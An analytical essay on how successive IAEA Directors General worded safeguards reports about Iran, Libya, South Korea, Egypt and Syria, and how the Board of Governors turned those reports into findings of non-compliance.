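Inspectors who find a discrepancy usually try to clear it up on the spot with the plant's operator or a government official. If that doesn't work, they brief their section head in Vienna, who reports to the division director and the Deputy Director General for Safeguards. Occasionally a separate "red team" tests the staff's conclusion about a country. Every month the Deputy Director General signs a list of discrepancies and anomalies for the Director General, so a serious case will rarely surprise the Director General. Most of the items on the list are minor and have causes such as broken equipment.

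The best-documented example of staff drafting a written report comes from Iraq, where a special unit called the Action Team did the work. Findlay relies on Gudrun Harrer's history of the inspections. The team's leader compiled each draft from the inspectors' daily reports from Baghdad. The legal division and the external relations office then checked it, and the Director General approved it "with or without changes". In 1997 a committee that included the Director General's chief of staff took over the checking. Some staff distrusted this because the Director General's office could now shape a report before it reached him.

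By one account, Blix made few changes to the drafts because he had consulted the staff, the Board and governments before a text reached him. ElBaradei and Amano both gave their own offices a larger role in drafting.

Before the Board debates a report, safeguards experts usually hold a technical briefing for the governors. The experts can say things there that the Secretariat would rather not put on paper. The Director General also learns how the governors are likely to react, including whether they would accept a conclusion of non-compliance, so the Board can influence the report it is supposed to judge.

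Along the way, the Director General and his staff make at least six choices:

- Whether to report at all. Heinonen maintains that inspectors suspected South Korea at least ten years before the IAEA acted on it. Other former safeguards officials dispute this, and outsiders can hardly check, because a decision not to report usually leaves no public trace.
- When to report. A delay gives an innocent state time to find its records. Heinonen complains that it also gives a guilty one time to fix the problem before the inspectors return.
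- Whether to write or speak. An oral report gives the Board notice without committing the Director General on paper. In Romania's case Blix's oral report was the only one.
- What to leave out. In 1997 the head of the Action Team drew up a list of open questions about Iraq's nuclear declaration. Blix thought some of them "very petty" and cut the list down to those he considered really open. American officials wanted more of them kept.
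- How to present intelligence. A government that supplies it may want to protect its source or to damage the accused state, and the accused state cannot easily answer evidence it has not seen.
- Which word to use for the conclusion.

Blix's handling of the satellite pictures in 1993 is a good example of how to present intelligence. The Board had never seen intelligence from a member state before, and North Korea objected that the IAEA was using information from a third party. IAEA officials replied that their own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. The case that something was missing rested on those samples, and the mismatch between them would have remained even if the pictures had turned out to be misleading. The pictures only explained why the inspectors wanted to see two particular sites. Blix also kept his claim about the sites modest, saying that the IAEA "had reason to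 believe" they were related to waste.

### Reasons to avoid the word, and an objection

Even a Director General who thinks a case is serious may have practical reasons not to write "non-compliance". Findlay gives three.

The evidence may not be strong enough for an outright accusation. If the Director General makes one and the Board then declines to support it, the Secretariat loses credibility. He is safer reporting the facts and his suspicions and letting the Board draw the conclusion.

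A report that doesn't use the word "non-compliance" may also be enough to get the state to cooperate. In Egypt's case, the mere threat of a report to the Board seems to have worked. But the state may use the time to hide or destroy evidence, as Findlay thinks Iran and Syria did.

Finally, using the word puts pressure on the Board to agree, and then to report the case to the Security Council. Once the Board does so, the IAEA has less control. The Board and the Council ask for more inspections and reports, often without providing more money. Findlay says this gives the Director General an organisational motive to keep control of a case.

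Of these reasons, only the worry about weak evidence concerns what the inspectors know, and it can't explain why ElBaradei avoided the word "non-compliance" in November 2003. He wrote that Iran had concealed many of its activities and had breached its agreement, and his own lawyers said a breach was the same accusation as non-compliance. That leaves the word's effect on Iran and on the Board as the explanation.

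Australia made much the same point at the time. In a discussion paper circulated at the Board on 26 November 2003, it argued that by avoiding "non-compliance" the Secretariat had let political judgments into what should have been a technical recommendation. The international commission that complained in 2009 about the IAEA's standard of proof took the same view. Findlay answers that one can argue the opposite, because by keeping to technical descriptions the Secretariat stayed out of a dispute over the meaning of non-compliance, in which any verdict it gave would have looked political.

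This answer would be stronger if the Secretariat had kept to technical descriptions, such as a list of undeclared materials and dates. But "breach" is a legal conclusion, and ElBaradei drew it. The critics are therefore right on the narrow point that he chose between two equivalent words because of the consequences.

But writing "non-compliance" would not have been neutral either, because the Board was divided and each of the available words helped one side. The United States wanted the word because of what it would lead to. In 1997, when it feared that a report on Iraq would sound too favourable, it had joined Britain in telling Blix to "stick to the facts" and leave conclusions about compliance to the Security Council. In 2003 it wanted the Secretariat to state the conclusion itself.

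Blix had been protected from this problem because he used the word for every breach, even one involving 100 milligrams of plutonium. As long as "non-compliance" was the standard label, using it implied little about how dangerous a state was. The Secretariat gave up that protection when it began to choose which breaches to call non-compliance. Findlay notes that by early 2016 it had not used the word in any of the cases after Iran's, which were Libya, South Korea, Egypt and Syria. ElBaradei reported that Libya, which had admitted to working on a secret nuclear weapons programme for years, was "in breach of its obligation to comply".

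Findlay approves of the 2003 decision because it leaves the Board responsible for declaring a state in non-compliance. He also expects the Secretariat to find it difficult to start using the word "non-compliance" again, except in the most blatant cases. A Director General who did so would seem to be saying that the new case was worse than Libya's.

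## How did ElBaradei word his reports, and what did the Board do?

ElBaradei took eight months to use the word "breaches". After the revelations of August 2002, he tried quiet diplomacy. Iran's vice-president agreed to receive inspectors that October, but Findlay recounts that ElBaradei's team did not reach Tehran until late February 2003, after what ElBaradei called "a long list of excuses". He gave the Board an oral report on 17 March and a written one on 6 June.

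In the June report, ElBaradei described uranium that Iran had received in 1991 and never declared. It consisted of 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (the compound that centrifuges enrich), 400 of uranium tetrafluoride and 400 of uranium dioxide, none of it enriched (IAEA, 2003). He wrote that Iran had "failed to meet its obligations" and called its failures "a matter of concern". Some readers already took this as a verdict, judging by the Arms Control Association's headline, *Iran Failed to Comply With Nuclear NPT, IAEA Reports* (2003). The United States wanted him to write "non-compliance". He replied that verification was "work in progress", and the Board's chair announced only that the governors shared his concern.

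In September the governors went further and decided it was "essential and urgent" that Iran remedy its failures by the end of October, as they recalled two months later in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003, paragraph 18). The governors were making a demand and had not yet made a finding. On 21 October, just before the deadline, Iran agreed with France, Germany and Britain to suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol, and admitted to the IAEA much of what it had been denying.

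ElBaradei set out these admissions in his report of 10 November (IAEA, 2003). Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years and laser enrichment for 12. It had enriched small amounts of uranium by both methods and separated a little plutonium. It had tested centrifuges with 1.9 kilograms of imported uranium hexafluoride, though it had earlier told inspectors that the missing gas had leaked through faulty valves. Iran said it had enriched uranium in centrifuges to no more than 1.2 percent uranium-235, compared with about 0.7 percent in natural uranium.

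ElBaradei acknowledged that the amounts were small. But he added that the breaches concerned "the most sensitive aspects of the nuclear fuel cycle", that Iran's policy of concealment had lasted "until last month", and that its many failures to report raised "serious concerns".

### "No evidence"

Two paragraphs later, ElBaradei wrote that "to date, there is no evidence" that the undeclared material and activities were related to a nuclear weapons programme. In the next sentence, he warned that because Iran had concealed so much, it would take some time before the IAEA could conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

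The first sentence drew most of the criticism. The Carnegie Endowment (2003), an American research institute, quoted it and added, "Not yet, anyway." Kenneth Brill, the American governor, told the Board that the IAEA was "dismissing important facts that have been disclosed by its own investigation". ElBaradei answered that the IAEA's reputation had grown since Iraq "because of our objectivity".

The dispute was partly about the meaning of "evidence". Findlay, following Carlson, thinks ElBaradei meant "proof". VOA, the American state broadcaster, understood him that way, reporting that the undeclared activities did not "prove" that a weapons programme existed. The sentence was true on that reading, but it is hard to defend if "evidence" means anything that makes a conclusion more likely, because 18 years of secret enrichment work is surely some evidence of one. Findlay calls the sentence technically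 true, unnecessary and "tone deaf", and thinks ElBaradei, as a lawyer, should have taken more care.

ElBaradei had used the same phrase earlier that year, when he told the Security Council that his inspectors had found "no evidence" of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. He was right, but the inspectors had been investigating Iraq, with interruptions, since 1991, whereas they had received Iran's main admissions only twenty days before he signed the report. He could have reported the same facts without seeming to clear Iran by writing that the inspectors could not yet determine what the activities were for.

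The governors adopted only some of his language. In their resolution of 26 November they "strongly" deplored Iran's "past failures and breaches", adding "as reported by the Director General". Findlay sees this as confirming ElBaradei's belief that the Board would repeat whatever term he chose. But the governors did not repeat "no evidence", and where he had written of "serious concerns", they noted "with the gravest concern" that Iran had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared facilities. They also promised to meet immediately and consider "all options" if further serious failures were discovered.

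### Nearly two years without a finding

In February 2004 ElBaradei reported that Iran had left details of its centrifuge research out of its supposedly full disclosure, and called this "a matter of serious concern". Iran nevertheless wanted its case taken off the Board's agenda in March. The European Union was willing to do this to encourage further cooperation, but the United States strongly opposed it. ElBaradei told all of them that the case should stay on the agenda until every question was resolved.

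The Western governors then disagreed about the resolution. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States wanted to condemn Iran, while the three European governments negotiating with Iran wanted milder language. According to Findlay, the United States and Iran each privately asked ElBaradei to help with the wording. He later recalled that "everyone signed off" on a text that pleased both. A Director General who helps draft the Board's response to his own report influences the judgment as well as supplying the facts.

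In June the Board deplored Iran's lack of "full, timely, and proactive cooperation" but made no finding. In November Iran signed the Paris Agreement with the Europeans, promising a fuller suspension of enrichment on condition that they would not support reporting Iran to the Security Council. The next day ElBaradei circulated a report that noted "good progress" in correcting the breaches, and the Board later put off a finding again.

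In the first half of 2005 ElBaradei sent the Board no written report on Iran at all. Goldschmidt, as head of safeguards, spoke to the governors instead, on 1 March and 16 June. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan (2006), in *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*, later forwarded the records of both statements to the Security Council. In March Goldschmidt told the governors about three matters that could have alarmed them:

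- Iran had begun digging a tunnel at its uranium conversion plant in Esfahan without telling the IAEA when it should have.
- Iran had produced a one-page, handwritten note of an offer that a foreign dealer made in 1987. The offer covered centrifuge drawings, materials for 2,000 machines and equipment for casting uranium metal.
- Inspectors had identified four areas of interest at Parchin, a military complex. Iran let them visit five buildings in one area, then refused a second visit.

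Goldschmidt said Iran had "failed to report" the tunnel in time, but he did not call this a breach or express concern about it. Findlay presumes ElBaradei chose oral reports to give the Paris Agreement time to work. The oral reports probably helped, since governors who wanted a tougher resolution had no new written assessment to quote.

### A mild report and a finding of non-compliance

The Paris Agreement collapsed anyway. Iran elected Mahmoud Ahmadinejad president in June 2005, and in August it removed the IAEA's seals at Esfahan and resumed converting uranium. The Board asked ElBaradei for a comprehensive report by 3 September.

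ElBaradei delivered the report a day early, and much of it favoured Iran. He wrote that there had been "good progress" in correcting the breaches and that inspectors had accounted for all the declared material. Laboratory results tended "on balance" to support Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched uranium particles found on its equipment had arrived on imported parts. But he still could not conclude that Iran had no undeclared material or activities. Some important questions remained open after two and a half years of intensive inspections, and he called Iran's full transparency "indispensable and overdue".

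ElBaradei also worked in private against a finding of non-compliance. Jenkins, then the British governor on the Board, later wrote that ElBaradei "made no secret of his self-assigned mission to save the member states" from a step he opposed, and that he argued the point with non-aligned governments. Findlay doubts that this changed any votes, because those governments had their own reasons to stand by Iran.

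The three European governments had lost patience by then. Their draft resolution would have reported Iran to the Security Council, but they dropped that provision when Russia and China objected. The Board adopted the rest on 24 September by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to the IAEA (2005). Venezuela voted against, and Russia and China abstained.

In the resolution, the governors found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" "constitute non compliance". Those failures were detailed in ElBaradei's report of November 2003 (GOV/2003/75), which was 22 months old, so the governors could make the finding without a new accusation from him. They also found, in the terms of Article III.B.4, that Iran's programme raised questions within the Security Council's competence.

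ElBaradei later wrote that the word "non-compliance" had made an eventual report to the Council "a certainty". In his next report, on 18 November, he listed the steps the Board had urged Iran to take but did not mention that it had found Iran in non-compliance.

The Board waited again that month because Russia had offered to enrich uranium for Iran at a joint venture in Russia. The *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) described the delay as another chance for Iran to choose diplomacy. Iran rejected the offer, and in January 2006 it removed seals from centrifuge equipment at Natanz.

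On 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against, and Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006) lists Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya and South Africa as abstaining. Some seats had changed hands since September, but the most important change was that Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, now voted in favour. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* describes persuading them as a major reason for the earlier delay. Findlay notes that the governors did not repeat the word "non-compliance".

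The Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. For the rest of his term, ElBaradei wrote in each report on Iran that the IAEA could verify that Iran had not diverted declared material, but was "not in a position to provide credible assurance" about undeclared material. During those years Iran went from no working centrifuges to about 8,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ElBaradei leaves nuclear watchdog with legacy of honesty, Iran leniency*. In 2009 the United States, France and Britain exposed another enrichment site, near Qom, and the Board censured Iran in ElBaradei's last week in office.

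### Libya, South Korea and Egypt

While the Iran case continued, ElBaradei reported three other states to the Board within twelve months. All three had failed to declare nuclear work but were cooperating by the time he reported on them.

| | Libya | South Korea | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared work | More than a decade of work on enrichment; documents on weapon design | Laser enrichment in 2000; uranium conversion and plutonium research in the 1980s | Uranium conversion, irradiation of uranium targets and reprocessing research, some of it 15 to 40 years old |
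| Amounts and enrichment | Imports included a cylinder of natural (unenriched) uranium hexafluoride | About 200 milligrams of enriched uranium; 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium irradiated; an earlier study of enrichment to 3 percent | Small amounts; particles of highly enriched uranium found later |
| ElBaradei's words | "in breach of its obligation to comply" (February 2004) | "failures", "a matter of serious concern" (November 2004) | "repeated failures", "a matter of concern" (February 2005) |
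| The Board's response | Found non-compliance; reported it to the Security Council for information only | No resolution; a summary by the chair | No resolution; a summary by the chair |

**Libya** announced in December 2003 that it would give up its weapons programmes, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. ElBaradei learned of the nuclear part from the Libyans. The next day, at his home, he berated American and British intelligence officers for not telling the IAEA. The Board itself supplied the word "non-compliance" and cited Article XII.C. It told the Security Council, in the same wording it had used for Romania, that the report was for information only.

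Findlay gives two reasons for this gentle treatment. With the invasion of Iraq in mind, Libya wanted an assurance that nobody would use the report as grounds for an attack, and governments hoped that Iran would see the benefits of confessing. The Security Council responded in April by welcoming Libya's steps.

ElBaradei closed the case in 2008 in very guarded language. He wrote that the issues were "no longer outstanding at this stage" and that some of Libya's statements were "not inconsistent" with the IAEA's findings. A footnote explained that the Secretariat used "consistent" when the available information supported a state's account. It used "not inconsistent" when it had too little information to confirm the account but no credible information that contradicted it. This is one of the few places where the Secretariat told the Board how confident it was and defined the terms it used.

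**South Korea** disclosed its experiments in August 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. It said scientists had carried them out without the government's knowledge. Even if the 200 milligrams had been pure uranium-235, they would have been 1/125,000 of a significant quantity. Blix had reported Romania for "non-compliance" over a similarly small amount of plutonium.

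ElBaradei had also used the phrase "a matter of serious concern" about Iran nine months earlier. The Board's chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, repeated it about South Korea but added that the quantity had "not been significant" and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. The American ambassador, whose government had wanted a quick finding against Iran, argued that South Korea's case was not worth reporting to the Security Council. South Korea had been lobbying hard in Washington not to be treated like Iran or North Korea.

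In his memoir ElBaradei claimed that the outcome vindicated the Secretariat's view that only some "degrees of non-compliance" should go to the Council. This implies that he considered South Korea non-compliant, though less so than Iran, something he had not told the Board.

Goldschmidt thought South Korea was clearly in non-compliance and called the Board's inaction "an unfortunate precedent". He pointed out that, according to ElBaradei's report, South Korea had refused to acknowledge its plutonium experiments in 1999 and had turned down requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. These refusals count against treating the case as a mere laboratory lapse. But South Korea had itself confessed to the laser experiments, whereas Iran confessed in 2003 only after inspectors and an opposition group had exposed much of its programme.

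**Egypt's** undeclared work came to light when IAEA safeguards staff read about it in published scientific papers. The case was awkward for ElBaradei, who was Egyptian and was standing for re-election. He later wrote that he had treated Egypt like any other country, and he blamed the problems on "sloppiness and neglect". According to Findlay, he was reportedly keen to pursue the case. But Heinonen says that Goldschmidt wanted to officially accuse Egypt of non-compliance, and ElBaradei's report did not. ElBaradei wrote of "concern" about Egypt's repeated failures and "serious concern" about South Korea's. He may have had technical reasons for the milder phrase, but because Egypt was his own country, he would have been wise to state them.

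In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Egypt's research centre at Inshas. After an IAEA official mentioned them at a conference, Egypt's ambassador sent a letter accusing the IAEA of incompetence or ill intent. ElBaradei told him to withdraw it, or the Board would hear in full about the "incompetence" that IAEA staff had encountered in Egypt. A conciliatory letter arrived a few days later. The Board never received a special report on the particles, but read about them in the annual Safeguards Implementation Report for 2008. In that report the Secretariat declared the earlier issues "no longer outstanding", although it had not identified the source of the particles. Goldschmidt called the standard conclusion on Egypt's declared material "misleading", because it was reassuring but did not cover what Egypt had failed to declare.

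Across the four cases, ElBaradei wrote "breach" about the two states that had tried to build enrichment programmes and only "failures" about South Korea and Egypt, where the research was small-scale. He was using a legal term to express how worried he was. The distinction makes sense as a measure of danger, but South Korea and Egypt had broken their agreements too.

### Who softened the reports?

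When ElBaradei stepped down, Carnegie Endowment analyst James Acton said that the Office of External Relations and Policy Coordination, which reported directly to ElBaradei, had played a growing role in drafting reports to the Board. Acton said the office "consistently" argued for softer language than the Safeguards Department, which ran the investigations. A Western diplomat told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody in Vienna knew when a report would appear, because the safeguards staff were "fighting with the director general".

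Both accounts come from outside the IAEA, and the diplomat was anonymous and hostile. But they fit the complaints of the two men who ran the Safeguards Department. Goldschmidt disagreed with ElBaradei's handling of South Korea and Egypt. Heinonen, who had succeeded Goldschmidt by January 2006, later disagreed with ElBaradei over whether to demand a special inspection in Syria.

ElBaradei and Heinonen also described one document differently, which suggests a difference between their two offices. In late 2005 Iran showed inspectors papers that included instructions for casting uranium metal into hemispheres. Iran said that the dealers had supplied the instructions without being asked. In his November report ElBaradei wrote that they concerned "hemispherical forms", but did not say what such forms are for. In a written brief for the Board on 31 January 2006, Heinonen added that the document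 was "related to the fabrication of nuclear weapon components".

A specialist would have understood ElBaradei's version, but some governors had no technical staff to explain it. Heinonen's brief supposedly contained facts and no assessments, but he also told the governors about alleged studies of uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile re-entry vehicle, which "could have a military nuclear dimension". Four days later they voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China had other reasons for changing their votes, so the timing does not prove that the brief changed the result.

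ElBaradei had a legal reason to be careful about weapons work. In September 2005 he told the Board that the IAEA had limited authority to investigate such work without "some nexus to nuclear material". The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) quotes him saying in an interview that year that he had no mandate "to look for every computer study on weaponization". According to the same study, the IAEA does not need such a link to ask for access to a site, though member states disagree about how far its rights extend where nobody suspects that nuclear material is present. The IAEA had also examined weapons work in Iraq and South Africa.

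By 2008 new intelligence from member states had made the subject impossible to avoid. ElBaradei gave it a separate heading in his reports, "Possible Military Dimensions", and told the Board that it was the "one remaining major issue". He judged the evidence "generally consistent" and detailed enough that it "needs to be addressed". These phrases put pressure on Iran to answer, but told the governors little about whether the IAEA's own experts believed the material. The Secretariat did not publish a detailed analysis until 2011, in an annex to one of Amano's reports.

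### Shielding Iran, or keeping the inspectors in?

ElBaradei's critics accused him of deciding what the Board could safely know. The diplomat who spoke to The Christian Science Monitor said ElBaradei believed that "if he tells the unvarnished truth, there will be a war", but "it isn't his job to play supreme arbiter; it is his job to report". Acton wrote that ElBaradei had regularly gone beyond his mandate and should have reported Iran's delays to the Board at once. Acton thought ElBaradei's conduct had lost the IAEA the confidence of many states, including some outside the West.

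The memory of Iraq helps to explain his caution. Findlay writes that ElBaradei was deeply affected by his and Blix's failure to prevent the invasion of 2003. He had some reason to fear another war. John Bolton, the American official responsible for arms control, wrote in his memoir that he wanted to use the Board to get Iran to the Security Council, after which he thought the United States could "do whatever might actually be necessary" to stop Iran from getting the bomb.

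ElBaradei gave a more modest explanation. He wrote that he avoided "non-compliance" and used synonyms such as "breach" or "violation" in order "not to prejudice the Board". This is the weakest part of his defence, because according to his own lawyers' advice, he had already given the Board his conclusion by using "breach". And if Jenkins is right, in 2005 he was privately urging governors not to make a finding, which is a much more direct way of influencing their judgment than his choice of words.

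ElBaradei's practical argument for keeping inspectors in the country is better. North Korea had left the NPT in January 2003, and he feared that Iran would do the same if the Board pushed too hard. Iran was also voluntarily letting inspectors use the wider powers of the Additional Protocol, and they were learning a good deal. Iran withdrew that permission immediately after the Board's vote in February 2006, so he was right that pressure could reduce inspectors' access. But Iran did not leave the NPT as he had feared, and it continued to accept regular inspections.

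He was also not always lenient. In October 2003 he gave Iran a stricter definition of the enrichment suspension than the Europeans knew about, which barred Iran from feeding uranium gas into centrifuges. His report that November listed the breaches on which the Board later based its finding of non-compliance. The critics have a stronger case about what he added to the facts, such as the "no evidence" sentence, and what he left out, such as the purpose of the hemispheres and the finding of non-compliance.

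Acton reported that the United States and most developed countries had backed Amano to succeed ElBaradei partly because they thought he was less likely to "soft-pedal" reports on Iran.

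## How did Amano word his reports, and what did the Board do?

Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, became Director General in December 2009 and took over the open investigations into Iran and Syria. He was more willing than ElBaradei to tell the governors what he thought had happened, but no more willing to call it "non-compliance". Both tendencies are clearest in his verdict on Syria.

### Syria's "very likely" reactor

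In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. The following April the United States told the IAEA that the building was a nuclear reactor that had not yet started operating. Syria said it was a military building connected with missiles. By then Syria had cleared the ruins, and it let inspectors see the site only once, in June 2008. ElBaradei reported the dispute without settling it and opposed a special inspection.

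Amano was cautious at first too. In late 2010 the IAEA (2010) wrote only of features "similar to what may be found at nuclear reactor sites". Six months later, although inspectors had not been back to the site, he concluded in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" and that Syria should have declared it.

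The evidence was circumstantial, but it came from several sources. The building was about the size of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Pictures that two governments took soon after the bombing showed what looked like a cylindrical radiation shield, shielding for heat exchangers and a spent fuel pond. The IAEA obtained its own radar image, which matched the pictures as far as its resolution allowed.

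The water pipes are perhaps the most revealing evidence, because Syria changed them. Syria said the pumps on the site supplied a civilian treatment plant about 5 kilometres away, but before the bombing nothing connected them to that plant. The pumps supplied the building, and another pipe led from the building back to the river, as a reactor's cooling system would require. After the bombing, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and laid a large new pipe to the treatment plant.

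Amano acknowledged that the samples from 2008 were weaker evidence. They contained particles of processed natural uranium, graphite and stainless steel. The graphite particles were too small for a purity test, the steel could have had other uses, and the IAEA could not establish where the uranium came from. Syria claimed it came from Israeli missiles, but the IAEA saw only a "low probability" of that. Amano defended the general method in a footnote, writing that the IAEA had accepted since the early years of comprehensive safeguards that absolute proof was impossible and that it had to draw "reasonable" inferences from all the available information.

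Amano did not use the words "breach" or "non-compliance" in the report. He hardly needed to, since a state that fails to declare a reactor as required has broken its agreement. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he said in June that Syria had had "ample time" to cooperate and that the IAEA had "enough information to draw a conclusion".

On 9 June 2011, the Board adopted the resolution *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). It found, "based on the report of the Director General", that Syria's secret construction was a "breach" and constituted "non-compliance", terms missing from Amano's report. The Board also reported the case to the Security Council. The vote was 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions and Mongolia absent, so fewer than half of the 35 members supported the finding. Findlay calls it the most divisive vote on non-compliance in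 the IAEA's history.

Russia and China voted against. Russia allowed that Syria might have done something wrong, but argued that a reactor that no longer existed could not threaten international peace, an objection that had little to do with the evidence. The Security Council did not act on the report, and in 2014 Russia tried and failed to have the Board take Syria off its agenda.

### Why acting on a "best assessment" seemed new

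Amano had called his conclusion the IAEA's "best assessment". According to press reports that Findlay cites, former American and IAEA officials thought the Board had set a precedent by acting on an assessment without definitive proof. Mark Fitzpatrick, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, welcomed the precedent because Syria had not been able to block a conclusion by refusing to cooperate. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards, called it "a new tool" but a weaker one than a clear determination of non-compliance. He would have demanded a special inspection first, because a refusal by Syria would have given the Board's report to the Security Council more substance.

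Syria's case differed from the earlier ones in its evidence more than in its standard of proof. If the test is whether a violation is more likely than not, as Carlson maintains, "very likely" easily meets it. But in the earlier cases the Board could rely on a state's own admissions, what inspectors had seen or an undisputed refusal of access. In Syria's case the violation itself was an inference about a building that no inspector had ever entered. The Board also didn't use paragraph 19, which would have spared it from deciding what the building was.

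At least one experienced inspector thought the inference was wrong. Yousry Abushady, an Egyptian who headed a different section of the Safeguards Department and had experience designing reactors, said it was "impossible" that the building had been a reactor. IAEA sources told Findlay that the department gave him a full hearing and overruled him. Abushady says he resigned in protest. Findlay reports that he lost credibility by complaining in a television interview about the IAEA's treatment of Egypt, which has no bearing on whether he was right about Syria. Amano did not mention the disagreement in his report. Because the governors were voting on a probability, it would have helped them to know that a specialist inside the IAEA rejected the inference, and why his colleagues were not persuaded.

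In the same report Amano settled the second Syrian matter, the uranium particles at the small research reactor in Damascus. Syria had admitted to unreported experiments there with tens of grams of a uranium compound, and in April 2011 it finally let inspectors visit the plant at Homs that had supplied the raw material. Amano wrote that Syria's statements were "not inconsistent" with the IAEA's findings and moved the issue to routine inspection. ElBaradei had called South Korea's failure to report its experiments "a matter of serious concern", but Amano wrote nothing similar about Syria's.

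### A blunter first report on Iran

Amano had already changed the tone on Iran in his first full report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (18 February 2010). ElBaradei had described the intelligence on weapons work as "generally consistent" and said it needed an answer. Amano called it "broadly consistent and credible" and wrote that it raised concerns about "past or current undisclosed activities" to develop a nuclear payload for a missile.

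The words "or current" were new. Crail pointed out in *IAEA Cites Possible Iran Warhead Efforts* that earlier reports had focused on alleged past work. Much of the underlying information was the same, because governments had been supplying it for years.

He also changed the standard closing sentence. ElBaradei had written that the IAEA was "not in a position" to give assurance about undeclared material, without saying why. Amano wrote that Iran had not provided "the necessary cooperation" for the IAEA to confirm that all its nuclear material was in peaceful use. Findlay recounts that Iran complained in September 2010 about "unusual" wording and asked for the sentence the IAEA uses for other states. Amano refused, saying that there was no standard formula and that the variety reflected "the evolving nature of the Iranian nuclear issue". Iran's complaint about consistency had some merit, but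 the sentence it wanted covers only declared material, and the dispute was about what Iran might not have declared.

Amano remained indirect on legal matters. Iran had failed to tell the IAEA in time about its decisions to build the enrichment plant near Qom and a power reactor at Darkhovin. He called this "inconsistent with its obligation". His legal adviser, Rautenbach, was just as guarded at the briefing on Syria six days later.

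The Board adopted no resolution on Iran between November 2009 and November 2011. The blunter language did not by itself produce one.

### The annex of November 2011

On 8 November 2011 Amano sent the governors the detailed analysis that ElBaradei had never given them. It filled a 14-page annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2011) and covered twelve areas, from procurement to missile design. The main allegation was that Iran's defence ministry had overseen a weapons project called the AMAD Plan, which senior officials halted "rather abruptly" in late 2003. Some of the work had allegedly resumed under other names.

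Three parts of the annex give an idea of the argument:

- **Detonators.** Iran had developed fast detonators that can fire almost simultaneously, and said they were for civilian and conventional military use. Amano acknowledged that such uses exist, "albeit few", but Iran had not explained why it needed the detonators.
- **Explosives.** A nuclear bomb of the implosion type needs a shell of explosive that squeezes the core evenly from all sides. According to one government, Iran tested a hemispherical shell of this kind in 2003. The dimensions matched the space that engineers were allegedly trying to fit into a missile's nose.
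- **Uranium.** In 2008 the IAEA could not show a connection between an alleged uranium project and the work on the missile. It had since seen documents that connected them.

The third part mattered legally as well as technically because Amano claimed to have found a "nexus to nuclear material". In 2005, ElBaradei had doubted that the IAEA could investigate weapons work without one.

The annex also had a section on the credibility of the information, which was new in an IAEA report. The largest source was a collection from one government, which ran to over a thousand pages and included letters, videos and engineering drawings. More than ten other governments had supplied information, and the IAEA had added satellite pictures, published papers and its own interviews. It had spoken to a member of the smuggling network that supplied Iran, and to a foreign explosives expert who had worked in Iran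 from about 1996 to 2002. Iran had confirmed some of the names, places and organisations in the documents, but dismissed the allegations as resting on forgeries. Amano judged the information to be "overall, credible".

Findlay compares the phrase to the way American intelligence agencies rate their sources and wants the IAEA to develop such ratings further. A governor learns more from these ratings than from "generally consistent". But "overall" applies to the information as a whole, so a reader cannot tell how much confidence the IAEA had in any single claim. The claim about a large explosive test in 2003, for example, rested on one government's information, although other sources supported that government's general account.

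In his summary, Amano wrote of "serious concerns" and said that some activities "may still be ongoing". He did not call the weapons work a "breach", and he asked only that Iran engage with the IAEA "without delay".

The Board's response was almost as restrained. On 18 November it expressed "deep and increasing concern" in a resolution that Security Council Report (2011) described as a compromise between Western states and Russia and China. The Board urged Iran and the IAEA to intensify their dialogue but made no new finding of non-compliance. The US State Department's *Iran IAEA Resolution Passes* (2011) recorded 32 votes in favour, with Cuba and Ecuador against and Indonesia abstaining. This call for talks with Iran received nearly twice as many votes as the Board's finding against Syria had five months earlier.

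Ten rounds of talks produced no agreement on how to conduct the investigation. In September 2012 the governors used the stronger language of paragraph 18, deciding that Iran's cooperation was "essential and urgent". According to the Arms Control Association, 31 states voted for the resolution, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador, Egypt and Tunisia abstained.

### The final assessment of 2015

On 14 July 2015 Iran and six powers, including the United States, agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The same day, Amano and Iran signed a "road-map" for resolving all the questions in the annex by the end of the year. Iran sent its explanations in August, and Amano issued his conclusions on 2 December in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

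He kept the central allegation and weakened several others.

| Subject | The report of November 2011, including its annex | The final assessment of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related work before the end of 2003 | Part of a "structured programme" | A "coordinated effort" that did not go beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills |
| Work after 2003 | Some activities "may still be ongoing" | Some activities, but not coordinated; "no credible indications" of any after 2009 |
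| The alleged uranium project | Meant to supply a secret enrichment programme | "Technically flawed and of low quality" beside what Iran already had |
| Bomb design information from smugglers | Iran may have received more than Libya did | No sign of work "directly traced" to it |
| Uranium metal and waste at a Tehran laboratory | 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg declared | The difference fell within measurement uncertainty |

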